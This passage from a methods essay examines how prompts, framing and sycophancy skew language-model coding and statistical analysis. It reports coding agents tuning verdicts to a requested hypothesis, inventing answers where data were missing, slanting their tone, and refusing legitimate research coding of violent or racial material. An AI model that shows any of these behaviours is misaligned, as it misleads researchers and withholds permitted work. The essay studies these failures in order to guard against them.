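The framing made very little difference to these scores. Mentioning Black men in the study description raised the share of human codes captured by one percentage point, against an average of 71%. Switching between the Black anthropologist and the African American Studies anthropologist changed the share of relevant codes by 0.4 points, against an average of 10%. Splitting the transcripts into short exchanges mattered much more, capturing 32 points more of the human codes than using whole interviews.

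But long lists score well on coverage, and the models produced about 3,000 different codes per run on average. If one identity had doubled the number of codes about racism and halved the number about hospital care, the two scores might not have changed, because the human coders had codes for both subjects.

The human coders had a framing of their own from reading the study protocol, which focused on risky sexual activity, earlier trauma, perceived community violence and feelings of retaliation. Three of those topics appear almost word for word among the 11 final codes. The coders could add others, and they might have found these three without the protocol. Zhu and colleagues kept the protocol out of the model's prompt so that the model would take its themes from the interviews. That was sensible, but it means they scored a model that hadn't seen the protocol against people who had.

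None of the three anthropologist identities implies a particular finding, either, but an investor's role can. In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), twelve models scored companies from their financial filings while taking on different investor roles, including a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. The study then moved the investor's outlook from the model's role to a profile of the user and kept the evidence the same. For the short seller's outlook, this reduced the effect on the evidence score by 51% to 87%, depending on the model. The models produced scores, so the result can't be applied directly to themes, but it suggests that a test using three kinds of anthropologist is weak evidence about a role with an interest in the answer.

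Some pipelines deliberately give their coding agents different viewpoints. *SFT-TA* (2025) describes one, Thematic-LM, that assigns agents distinct identities to encourage divergent themes. In *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), three agents separately coded the same 600 Reddit posts about teenagers and AI. One focused on what the posts literally described, one on experience, and one on relationships and norms. The study recorded which agent wrote each code before pooling them, so its data could be used to compare the viewpoints. Repeated runs of each agent would also be needed to separate a viewpoint's effect from random variation between runs.

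*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a single sentence, in this case about the interviewee, can change the themes a model names. The study used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories as chapters of a book. Three small open models summarised each story and listed the person's core values, which served as themes. The models got only the transcript under one prompt, while the other prompt added a sentence giving the person's self-reported race and gender, for example that the interviewee was a Black woman.

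Each model summarised each story five times per prompt. For each value, Subbiah and colleagues calculated the share of people for whom that value appeared in at least one of the five summaries, with and without the added sentence, and subtracted the second share from the first. This is the drift formula applied to themes, although the added sentence was about the speaker and no prompt included a wanted result.

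With the sentence added, one Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Another listed perseverance less often for Black women. All three models became less likely to list self-awareness or some form of personal growth for Black men. The transcripts had not changed, so a researcher comparing groups would have found a difference that came partly from the prompt.

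Subbiah and colleagues say that many of their significant shifts were small. They also made 240 comparisons (20 common themes for four groups and three models), so some results that appeared in only one model may be due to chance. The result for Black men is harder to dismiss because it recurred, though not always for the same value. As with the party names in the previous section, leaving out the label is a simple precaution if the analysis doesn't need it, but the transcript itself may still reveal who is speaking.

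### What the models left out

In the firearm study, the largest omission came from refusals, which were unrelated to the analyst's identity. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. They most often cited the graphic violence in the men's accounts, even though the prompts presented the work as research. A racial slur in the transcript almost always led to a refusal, even when the speaker did not mean it as an insult. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were central to the original study.

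The quality scores were barely correlated with the refusal rate, so they were little help in detecting refusals. The best run with each model matched all 11 human codes before a later step grouped the model's codes. An analyst who saw only the finished list could easily assume that the model had coded every passage. Current models may refuse less often, but a pipeline should still count refusals and show which passages they affected.

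Other omissions are harder to count because the model returns a fluent summary. Three psychology students on Subbiah and colleagues' project read eight of the life stories and judged the models' summaries. Every summary of one interview left out a brother's death. Another woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, and the summaries didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest safety training may be responsible. One summary attributed "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described growing up with few positive interactions with them.

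The themes were mostly positive. Even without the sentence on race and gender, resilience, family and personal growth were the most common values. Subbiah and colleagues connect this with language models' tendency to end stories on a hopeful note. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asked how the person finds meaning in life and then asked for core values. A painful event, such as a brother's death, is difficult to give as an answer to either question. The team didn't vary those questions, so the study can't separate a standing bias toward positive themes from the effect of asking about meaning. Asking instead what had been hardest in the person's life would help separate the two.

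In a related result, Simons found that none of GPT-5's 450 interpretations treated the footnote as a veiled rebuke, although the model identified the missing credit in 41 of the 45 runs that asked it to check. It usually interpreted the note as managing an idea's history or playing down a disagreement. Simons suggests that training models to be agreeable may make them avoid interpretations that involve conflict. This result and the positivity bias in the health project make a general tendency toward milder readings plausible, but none of the three studies isolates its cause.

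If the rota team hoped to show that nurses like the app, it would welcome the theme "Nurses can keep family matters private", and the refused request for the father's scan might go unreported. Comparing prompts would not reveal this preference for welcome themes, just as it would not reveal any other bias that is present under every prompt.

### Eight drafts of one prompt

Repeatedly revising a prompt can also fit it to the analyst's taste. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, the software-engineering study in which experts preferred the model's codes in 61% of blind choices, the coding prompt went through eight versions. The early ones produced broad codes, vague labels and passages that weren't in the interviews. The researchers tested drafts against human codes and kept adding instructions. The final prompt called the model a world-class researcher, stated the research question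 and asked for succinct, specific codes that used gerunds. It also included the descriptions of "excellent" work from the study's own scoring rubric.

Some of these changes, such as fewer invented quotes, were clear improvements, but others were closer to a matter of taste. One interviewee, asked how the company promoted diversity, answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". Many readers would prefer the second label because it is more specific and uses the gerund that the prompt asked for. But both labels turn a criticism of the company into a remark about what the employee perceives.

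The human codes were not revised in a comparable way. They came from an earlier study of the same interviews, and the two people who wrote the prompts had also worked on that study. The evaluators therefore compared a model's codes from an eighth draft with human codes written before the rubric existed. The four evaluators did not help design the prompts, but all were co-authors of the paper.

The 61% also depends heavily on one evaluator, who chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23. The other three together chose them 38 times out of 72, or 53%. On these figures, the model's codes were competitive with the human ones, but it is less certain that evaluators generally prefer them.

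In a second round, the evaluators used the rubric to score codes the model produced alone. Relevance to the research question averaged 3.04 out of 4, and the balance between surface and underlying meaning averaged 2.59. The relevance score is less impressive when the prompt contains both the question and the standard for judging relevance. The explanations attached to the codes scored highest, at 3.21, but evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better, and the paper cautions that polished wording can influence judgments of quality.

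After this much tuning, the evaluators' preference partly measures how well the prompt describes what they like. It can't show whether the codes are more faithful to the interviews.

Suppose the rota analyst's third draft of the prompt produces the code "relieved not to explain herself to Maureen". The analyst wants to know how the app has damaged working relationships, so she considers the code off-topic and adds an instruction to focus on lost contact. The fourth draft produces tidier codes, without that one. Colleagues with the same interest would probably prefer the fourth set, even in a blind comparison. If the analyst has kept the output of every draft, anyone can see that the code for the nurse's relief disappeared between the third and the fourth.

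## What happens when the analyst states a belief or asks for support?

No prompt in the trials on codes and themes stated which result the analyst believed in or wanted. Researchers have tested such prompts, but mostly with AI agents that analyse numbers. Some of the prompts stated a belief about the answer, and others asked for analyses that supported a particular answer. Asking for support generally had a much larger effect than stating a belief.

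### Why a model might agree

Training is one cause of sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to what the user believes or seems to want. During the training of chat models, people rate or compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Raters can't always tell whether an answer is right and may prefer one that agrees with them, in which case the training also rewards agreement. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, describes this explanation and evidence that further training on artificial examples can reduce the tendency.

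A model also treats what the user writes as information about the task, which it often is. If an analyst who has spent a month on the ward writes that the nurses distrust the rota app, a sensible assistant would consider that when coding the answer "I still ring the ward to check". One definition in the review counts as sycophancy only the part of the shift that exceeds what the evidence justifies, which is the shift a Bayesian reasoner would make. Suppose the answer alone gives a 40% chance that the phone call shows distrust, or odds of 2 to 3, and the analyst is twice as likely to state the belief if it is true of this nurse as if it is false. The odds double to 4 to 3, which is 57%. Moving to 57% is therefore a reasonable use of the analyst's belief, and if a model moves to 95%, only the shift beyond 57% counts as sycophancy.

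When coding is meant as measurement, even the move to 57% is a problem, because the analyst wants to use the codes to test the belief. If the belief helped produce the codes, an analyst who cites them as evidence for it is counting the belief twice.

Ye and colleagues also separate explicit sycophancy, where the output openly agrees with the user, from implicit sycophancy, where it favours the user's view through tone, emphasis or omission. Suppose twelve nurses miss talking to Dana, forty like swapping shifts from home, and the analyst believes the app isolates people. The statement "Most nurses feel isolated" would be explicitly sycophantic and false. A summary could be implicitly sycophantic even if every sentence in it were true, for example by quoting three of the twelve at length and leaving out the forty.

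Researchers have mostly studied explicit sycophancy, which is easier to score. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered explicit agreement with a factual error and 11 covered the implicit form. For opinions and interpretations, which are closer to themes, 30 covered the explicit form and 16 the implicit. (A paper could count more than once.) A model that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark based on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one based on personal advice.

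### The same analysis under three prompts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) compared a stated belief with a request for support. They used the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits and health care, which 73 teams of human researchers had already studied using identical data. Those teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

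Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. A coding agent is a system that lets a model write and run its own programs. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, carried out the analysis, listed its estimates and gave a verdict on the hypothesis. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and no memory of earlier runs.

For another 20 runs each, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who therefore favours tougher immigration laws. A further 20 runs each had no such belief. Instead, the prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The number of runs that ended in "support" was as follows:

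| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Request for results that fit | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had almost no effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average effect of immigration went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and the small rise in "support" verdicts could easily be chance. When given the belief, Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex tended to build more elaborate models, but these changes didn't push the results in one direction. Among the human teams, those with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013 and neutral ones −0.001. Nobody assigned the human researchers their views, though, so other differences between the teams may explain that gap.

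The prompt gave the agents the belief as part of a role, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a user who held it. The effect might be even smaller with such a user, as it was in the study of investor roles described earlier.

Asking for results that fit the hypothesis had a large effect on Claude Code's verdicts but a much smaller one on its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, and so favoured the hypothesis, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to rule out a real increase for Claude Code. But about three-quarters of its estimates still gave the hypothesis no significant support, while 90% of its verdicts supported it.

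### How a missing decision rule made room for the request

With the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and had to turn them into one verdict. It could do this with a decision rule. In one plan, for instance, it would declare support if at least four of six outcomes showed a negative effect with p < 0.05. When the agent writes such a rule before the analysis and follows it, the estimates determine the verdict. Without a rule, the agent weighs the estimates afterwards and can plausibly argue either way from 53 mixed results.

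With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, and the only two "support" verdicts came from the nine runs without one. When the prompt asked for support, 12 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Strict rules that required a certain number of significant outcomes appeared in two plans instead of six, and only two conclusions quoted the planned rule, down from ten.

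Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly avoided rules instead of loosening them. They found only three runs in which it loosened a standard. In one, Claude Code declared support because 16 of the 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction, a test that didn't require any of them to be statistically significant.

Missing rules can't explain the whole change, because the number of plans without one rose only from nine to 12. Eighteen runs ended in support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have too. Either those rules were easier to satisfy or Claude Code didn't apply them when it wrote its conclusion. Codex's results are further evidence that a missing rule isn't enough to produce the change. None of its 20 neutral plans had a rule, yet the request added only two "support" verdicts. The lack of a rule allowed the request to affect the verdict, but the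 effect was far larger for Claude Code than for Codex.

Claude Code was also doing roughly what the prompt asked, although the standard task instructions told the agents not to tune their results. Here the agent did the selecting that an analyst does when they try many prompts and keep the most welcome answer.

### Do the estimates always hold steady?

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses with four models and three datasets, one of them about whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, but telling the agent to look for supporting analyses had a much larger effect. The share of runs reporting support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that pushed hardest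 for confirmation than with the one that described the hypothesis as implausible.

In two of the three datasets, the agents that sought confirmation also reported smaller p-values. Bertran and colleagues had another model audit every run. It rejected about a third of all runs and more than half of those in which the agent was told to seek confirmation. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it.

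In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) used simulated hospital prices, so they knew how much mergers had raised them. They gave 14 models the same data and changed the opening of the request from "I want to determine whether" hospitals raise prices to "I want to show that" they do, or that they don't. When the user wanted to show no rise, several of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, reported much smaller effects. The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording often shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that is good at working out what a user means may also be good at noticing which result the user wants.

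Some of the conflict with the immigration study may come from what each team counted as an estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues collected every estimate a run produced. Bertran and colleagues used the one each agent reported as its main result. Allen and Peterson took the effect from the written answer, and entered zero if the answer was that there was no effect. Suppose an agent runs the same fifty regressions under both prompts but picks a different one to report. Its estimates would look stable in the immigration study but appear to shift in the other two. The agents may also have run different analyses, since the auditor found that those told to seek confirmation searched through alternatives far more often.

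### When the data can't answer the question

An agent under pressure may also report a result it couldn't have computed. In a companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex, running slightly older models, the data and code behind 54 published papers. The agents had to rerun the analyses and answer 221 questions about the results. The data needed for ten of these questions were missing, so the right answer was "No Data".

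The team then repeated the test with the published paper included. In a third version, they also nudged the agents by telling them to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the paper's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Material given | Claude Code, all 221 | Claude Code, the ten | Codex, all 221 | Codex, the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
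| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Plus the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90% |
| Plus the paper and the nudge | 94.1% | 70% | 74.1% | 60% |

Claude Code did slightly better overall with the nudge than with only data and code, and Codex did much better. The share of questions Codex failed to complete fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. But on questions that had no answer, both nudged agents often invented a result using numbers from the paper. This is hard to see in the overall score because those questions make up less than 5% of the total.

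The middle row of the table suggests that Alizadeh and colleagues are only partly right to blame the nudge. Claude Code was already inventing results when it had the paper but no nudge, apparently because seeing the expected number was enough, and the nudge didn't make it worse. The nudge does seem to matter for Codex, whose correct answers on these questions fell from 27 of 30 to 18 of 30 with it.

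### A true report with a slanted tone

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model finished statistics and asked it only to explain them. They prepared four summaries: one with a real effect, one with an apparent effect that had another explanation, one with clearly no effect, and one with a sample too small to settle the question. They paired each summary with each of four instructions: a neutral one, a request for honesty, an instruction to search hard for signs that the finding mattered, and an instruction to look only for flaws. They collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in all.

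Another model judged whether each response drew the wrong conclusion (a factual shift) or drew the right one in slanted language (a tonal shift). With the neutral and honest instructions, neither kind exceeded 13% for any summary. The other two instructions had these effects:

| Data | Seek support: factual | Seek support: tonal | Seek flaws: factual | Seek flaws: tonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 3% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
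| Effect with another explanation | 0% | 13% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear absence of effect | 0% | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| Sample too small | 100% | 97% | 70% | 100% |

When the data clearly showed no effect and the model was told to seek support, it never misreported the result, but its tone was slanted in 90% of the responses. Checking only the conclusions would not have revealed this slant.

Other parts of the table are harder to interpret. When the sample was too small and the model was told to seek support, it usually erred in the opposite direction and reported firmly that there was no effect, so the 100% in that row doesn't measure agreement with the user. The judge also marked most responses in that cell as both factual and tonal shifts, although a tonal shift is supposed to leave the conclusion correct. It did the same when the model looked for flaws in a real effect, so the two categories overlap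 most in the cells with the most factual shifts. Tonal shifts are also hard to interpret when the model is told to look only for flaws, because that instruction practically calls for a harsh tone.

Balani and Panda also describe an earlier experiment by Asher and colleagues, in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results because they considered them misconduct. The agents did search for such results when the request described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The request in the immigration study also sounded respectable, since it asked for "analytically defensible" alternatives.

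### What carries over to coding text

The studies of immigration, reproduction and reporting all concern statistics, so they apply to qualitative coding only by analogy. In the immigration study, the agent chose which regressions to run, but software then calculated each estimate from the data. The verdict was a single judgement about all the estimates, and often no rule constrained it.

Coding has a similar structure. Giving the code DISTRUST to one survey answer resembles estimation, because it is a small decision about a few words and the codebook limits it. Naming a theme or summarising the results resembles the verdict, because it is a judgement about hundreds of codes at once and analysts seldom write a rule for it. If the analogy holds, a request for support should change themes and summaries more than it changes codes.

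Take the neutral coding of the 200 nurses, in which 60 answers got DISTRUST. Without changing any codes, a model could write either of these summaries:

- "Many nurses distrust the app, and some screenshot every swap in case it disappears."
- "Most nurses expressed no distrust of the app, though some double-check its decisions."

Both are accurate, but an analyst who had asked for evidence of distrust would probably get the first, and measuring agreement on the codes would not detect this.

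A decision rule could help here too. Before coding starts, the analyst might decide to call a theme widespread only if at least a third of the nurses express it, and to give the count in every summary. Distrust, at 60 of 200, wouldn't count as widespread, and readers would see the number instead of "many". A reflexive analyst wouldn't judge a theme by a threshold, but could still write down in advance what would count against it. Someone also has to check that the summary follows the rule, because many of Claude Code's runs reached "support" even with a rule in the plan.

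The reproduction study suggests that a model may offer weak quotes to support earlier findings included in the prompt. For example, an analyst might mention that nurses at another hospital felt isolated and ask for quotes about isolation when the interviews contain nothing on the subject. Ronaghi and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this when their model's answers stayed too close to the examples in their questions. The analyst can at least tell the model that "no relevant passages" is an acceptable answer.

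The analogy is weakest where it compares codes with estimates. Anyone who runs the same regression program on the same data should get the same coefficient, whatever result the agent was aiming for. Codes have no such check. A model must judge for itself what "I still ring the ward to check" means, and a second run only makes that judgement again. But when a nurse writes "I don't trust it", the words leave little room for interpretation, so the code will probably be as stable as an estimate.

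A belief may also affect codes more than it affected the regressions, because the analyst's opinion about the nurses might seem to help explain an ambiguous remark, whereas an opinion about immigration can't change the arithmetic. The party-name experiment gives some support for this worry, since a name alone changed the codes.

There is also some direct evidence on labels. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, then told them their answer was wrong. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of the labels changed, and about three times as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11%.

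The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The reported changes should have lowered average accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of only 6.3 points. The task was also unusually hard. The models' first answers were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models had little basis for defending them.

An analyst who writes "You found very little isolation. Please look again" is disputing the labels of a whole dataset. Some codes would probably change after any request to look again, so the analyst would also need to ask without mentioning isolation to see how many changes came from the complaint.

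## Can the choice of prompt alone change a study's conclusion?

Suppose the rota analyst expects night nurses to distrust the app more than day nurses do, because nobody is in the office at night to explain a refusal. The analyst keeps this expectation out of the prompt. The model's codes show no difference between the shifts with the first version of the prompt, so the analyst rewords it a few times. The codes from the fourth version show a difference, and the analyst reports it.

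The slant comes from the analyst's choice of which output to keep. This isn't sycophancy, because the model never received the analyst's view, and a reader who checked the published prompt for loaded wording would find none. An analyst can choose this way in good faith, as with the successive drafts of a prompt described earlier.

P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases the rate of false findings. Prompts add to this flexibility, and an analyst can reword one in a minute.

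### Five reasonable prompts

In this invented example, 100 day nurses and 100 night nurses answered the survey, and the two shifts really distrust the app equally. The analyst tries five prompts with the same codebook:

| Change to the prompt | Day nurses with DISTRUST | Night nurses with DISTRUST | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 33 | 0.54 |
| Codes listed in another order | 27 | 36 | 0.17 |
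| "Comments" instead of "answers" | 31 | 32 | 0.88 |
| Definitions moved to the end | 24 | 38 | 0.03 |
| Model gives a reason first | 28 | 35 | 0.29 |

Any of these prompts would pass as reasonable. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance that at least one of k independent tests produces one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 23% for five tests. But these tests aren't independent. All five prompts code the same 200 answers, and most answers get the same code every time. If two prompts agreed on every answer, trying the second would add no risk at all.

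Kappa shows how much the formula overstates the risk. When the codes have nothing to do with the shifts, and two prompts mark equally many answers, the correlation between their test results equals the kappa between their codes. With a kappa of 0.8 between every pair of prompts, and test results that roughly follow a normal distribution, the chances are:

| Prompts tried | If the tests were independent | If kappa between prompts is 0.8 |
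|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |

These chances are about half as large for an analyst who would report only a difference in the expected direction, but trying five similar prompts still more than doubles the risk.

Both columns assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to which shift a nurse works. If the mistakes differ between day and night nurses, as in the earlier example, a single prompt can produce a false difference far more than 5% of the time, and the simple formula could understate the risk.

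### Thirteen million labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion, accidental or deliberate, that results from how a researcher set up the model.

Eighteen models, ranging from ones with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled texts for 37 tasks taken from 21 published social-science studies. In one task, coders had sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing. Others covered the stance of tweets, the topics of open survey answers, and whether a text was polite or humorous. With five to seven prompts per task, the models produced 13 million labels.

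The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression on the human labels and treated its result as correct, then ran the same regression on the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They distinguish four errors:

| Error | Meaning | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
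|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | A significant difference with the model's labels but not with the human labels | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | A significant difference with the human labels but not with the model's | 32% | 59% |
| Type S | Significant differences in opposite directions | 4% | 16% |
| Type M | Significant differences in the same direction but of different sizes | 41% off on average | 77% off on average |

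The overall error rate is the average of how often a model was wrong when the human labels showed no difference (Type I) and how often it was wrong when they did show one (Type II plus Type S). GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the 18 models, at 31%. The smallest models had rates of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. The paper's closing recommendations don't match these results, giving slightly lower figures of about 27% for large models and 47% for the smallest.

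Type II errors, or missed differences, were the most common kind for every model, though GPT-4o produced false positives almost as often. This is expected, because noisy labels make real differences harder to detect. The false positives are more surprising, because random labels produced them only 8% of the time. GPT-4o's rate of 26% suggests that its mistakes were often related to the groups being compared, as GPT-3.5's were in the interviews with Rohingya refugees.

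High accuracy didn't prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations reached an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk ranged from 5% for humour to over 65% for some kinds of political text.

Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's error rate only from 37% to 32%. All 18 models are well behind current ones, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for a study done today.

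### Was it the prompt or the model?

Baumann and colleagues also asked how easily someone could produce a wrong conclusion on purpose. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the prompt, because a manipulator in this test can also switch models. There are roughly a hundred combinations to choose from, including models that no careful researcher would use. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced the first two figures to 70% and 68%, but that still allows switching. This matters because, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out, each model has its own pattern of errors, so an estimate based on the labels depends on which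 model produced them. An analyst who had to keep to one model would have only five to seven attempts and would presumably succeed less often.

In a regression that predicted when conclusions would be wrong, prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance, and the regression as a whole explained only 15% of the variation. It compared prompts with and without examples, and detailed prompts with brief ones, but not paraphrases, which are what an analyst would be choosing among. The result suggests that no style of prompt is reliably safe, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless.

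### Are the human labels good enough to judge by?

In a blog post also called *Language Model Hacking*, the researcher Dallas Card finds the main result convincing but questions the error rates. The human labels came partly from crowdworkers, who may sometimes have been less accurate than a strong model. If so, some of the "missed" differences were never there, and Card wonders whether some of the original studies involved p-hacking. P-hacking can't be the whole explanation, because Baumann and colleagues generated about half of the hypotheses themselves.

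Many of those generated hypotheses split the texts by whether they contain a certain word, and Card notes that the word may also influence the model's label. Few researchers would propose such hypotheses, but the overall rates combine them with the serious ones.

The significance threshold also affects how many errors are counted. If the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's give p = 0.04, the result counts as a false positive under the rule, although the two p-values are almost the same. Errors peaked near p = 0.05, where the risk of a false positive approached 70%. Card attributes this to the use of a threshold rather than to language models. In Card's view, almost any two groups differ a little, so whether a test detects the difference depends mostly on the amount of data. Splitting the texts at random would guarantee that there is no real difference between the groups, and Card wishes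 the team had made more use of the random splits in its data.

Baumann and colleagues also report that tasks on which people agreed were no safer than others. This is weak evidence because they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which left many tasks with perfect agreement.

None of these objections affects the finding that different set-ups can lead to opposite conclusions, because that can be shown by comparing the results with one another, without knowing the correct answer. The objections do affect the 31% figure, which mixes the models' errors with human errors and borderline cases. Separating these would require knowing how often a second team of people would have changed the conclusion.

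### Three published papers, recoded

*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) provides that comparison on a small scale. It uses three published papers, two co-written by members of the team, on experiments in which people exchanged messages while playing games for money. Two of the papers use what players wrote to predict what they did. In a trust game, for example, players were more likely to cooperate after a promise. The third found that elected leaders were more likely to send relevant messages.

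For each paper, three research assistants recoded the messages from the original categories. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat) got the same materials and coded everything five times. The majority decided each code. The team then repeated 12 of the papers' statistical tests with each coding, counting p < 0.1 as significant. The last row below follows from the p-values they print:

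| Codings compared | Same direction | Same significance |
|---|---|---|
| Models and new human coding | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| New human coding and original | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Models and original | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Baranski and colleagues conclude that the models' coding is reliable, because it differs from the new human coding no more than the new human coding differs from the original. The papers' main conclusions largely survived. But the second row shows that new human coders changed the significance of a quarter of the tests. The larger study's rule would count each of those changes as an error. Only seven results in the last row match, although in three of the five mismatches the new human coding departed from the original in the same way.

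The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Baumann and colleagues judged every model and prompt separately, including very weak models, on thousands of hypotheses that were often artificial. Baranski and colleagues combined 15 codings from three decent models and tested published claims, several with p-values below 0.001. Strong effects remain detectable even with a good deal of miscoding. Baranski and colleagues also ran only 12 tests. Two of the 12 were mismatches, or 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 45%, which includes 31%.

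A simulation in the smaller study also helps explain why good agreement doesn't prevent missed effects. A simulated human coder matches the truth 90% of the time, and a simulated model matches that coder 82% of the time. The kappa between the model and the coder is 0.64, the same as between two human coders. But the model repeats the coder's mistakes and adds its own. A true effect of 0.15 shrinks to about 0.12 with the human codes and 0.08 with the model's codes, and with the model's codes it is usually no longer significant.

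Changing the prompt alone changed one of the study's results. In the bargaining game, two players could share the money and leave out the third. The models found such proposals in 21% of conversations, while the new human coders found them in 40%. The models often misread players' shorthand, such as "50-50 me you?", which caused the gap. The team tried three other prompts, one of which explained the shorthand and gave the models more context from earlier rounds. With that prompt, the models found these proposals in 43% of conversations, and their agreement with the human coders (kappa) rose from 0.46 to 0.76.

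That prompt also restored two published results that had fallen short of significance, lowering their p-values from 0.110 to 0.058 and from 0.100 to 0.043. Neither of the other two new prompts restored both. The new human coding gave p = 0.38 for the second result, so the prompt moved this result further from the human one even though it brought the codes closer to the human coders'.

The researchers had a sound reason to change the prompt, since the models had misunderstood the players. But they knew the published results, and they revised the prompt after looking at the same messages they then used to test it. The paper would look the same if someone had chosen that prompt for its p-values.

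One safeguard is to choose the prompt by its accuracy, before seeing the result of interest, and to report accuracy on texts not used to make the choice. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, suggest dividing the human-coded texts into three parts. The analyst revises prompts freely on 10–20% of them, picks the best candidate on another 40–60%, and measures its agreement with the human codes on the rest. This keeps the choice of prompt from inflating the reported agreement, but it doesn't stop an analyst from rerunning the group comparison while choosing.

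### Correcting the result with human codes

A different approach is to accept that the model makes mistakes, estimate them and subtract them. People code a random sample of the texts, and the analyst compares their codes with the model's:

corrected share = model's share of all texts + (human share − model's share in the sample)

Suppose the survey has 2,000 answers and the model codes 39% of them as DISTRUST. Human coders then apply that code to 66 of a random 200 answers (33%), while the model applied it to 80 of the same 200 (40%). The model's share in this sample is 7 points higher than the human coders' share, so the corrected share for the whole survey is 39 − 7 = 32%.

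If the people and the model disagreed on 20 of the 200 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. With the 200 human codes alone, it would be 6.5 points. Reducing it to 4.5 without the model would take about 400 human codes, so with the model, people need to code only half as many answers.

The correction also removes most of what an analyst could gain by choosing among prompts. If another prompt led the model to label 50% of all the answers DISTRUST, the model would overcount in the sample too, and the formula would subtract the excess. Corrected results still vary a little from prompt to prompt, so an analyst could pick the most convenient one.

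Comparing day and night nurses requires a correction for each group, which means fewer human codes for each. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the idea to regression and similar analyses. In its simplest form, their method keeps the model's code (1 or 0) for every text outside the sample. For a text in the sample, it uses

model's code + (human code − model's code) / chance of selection

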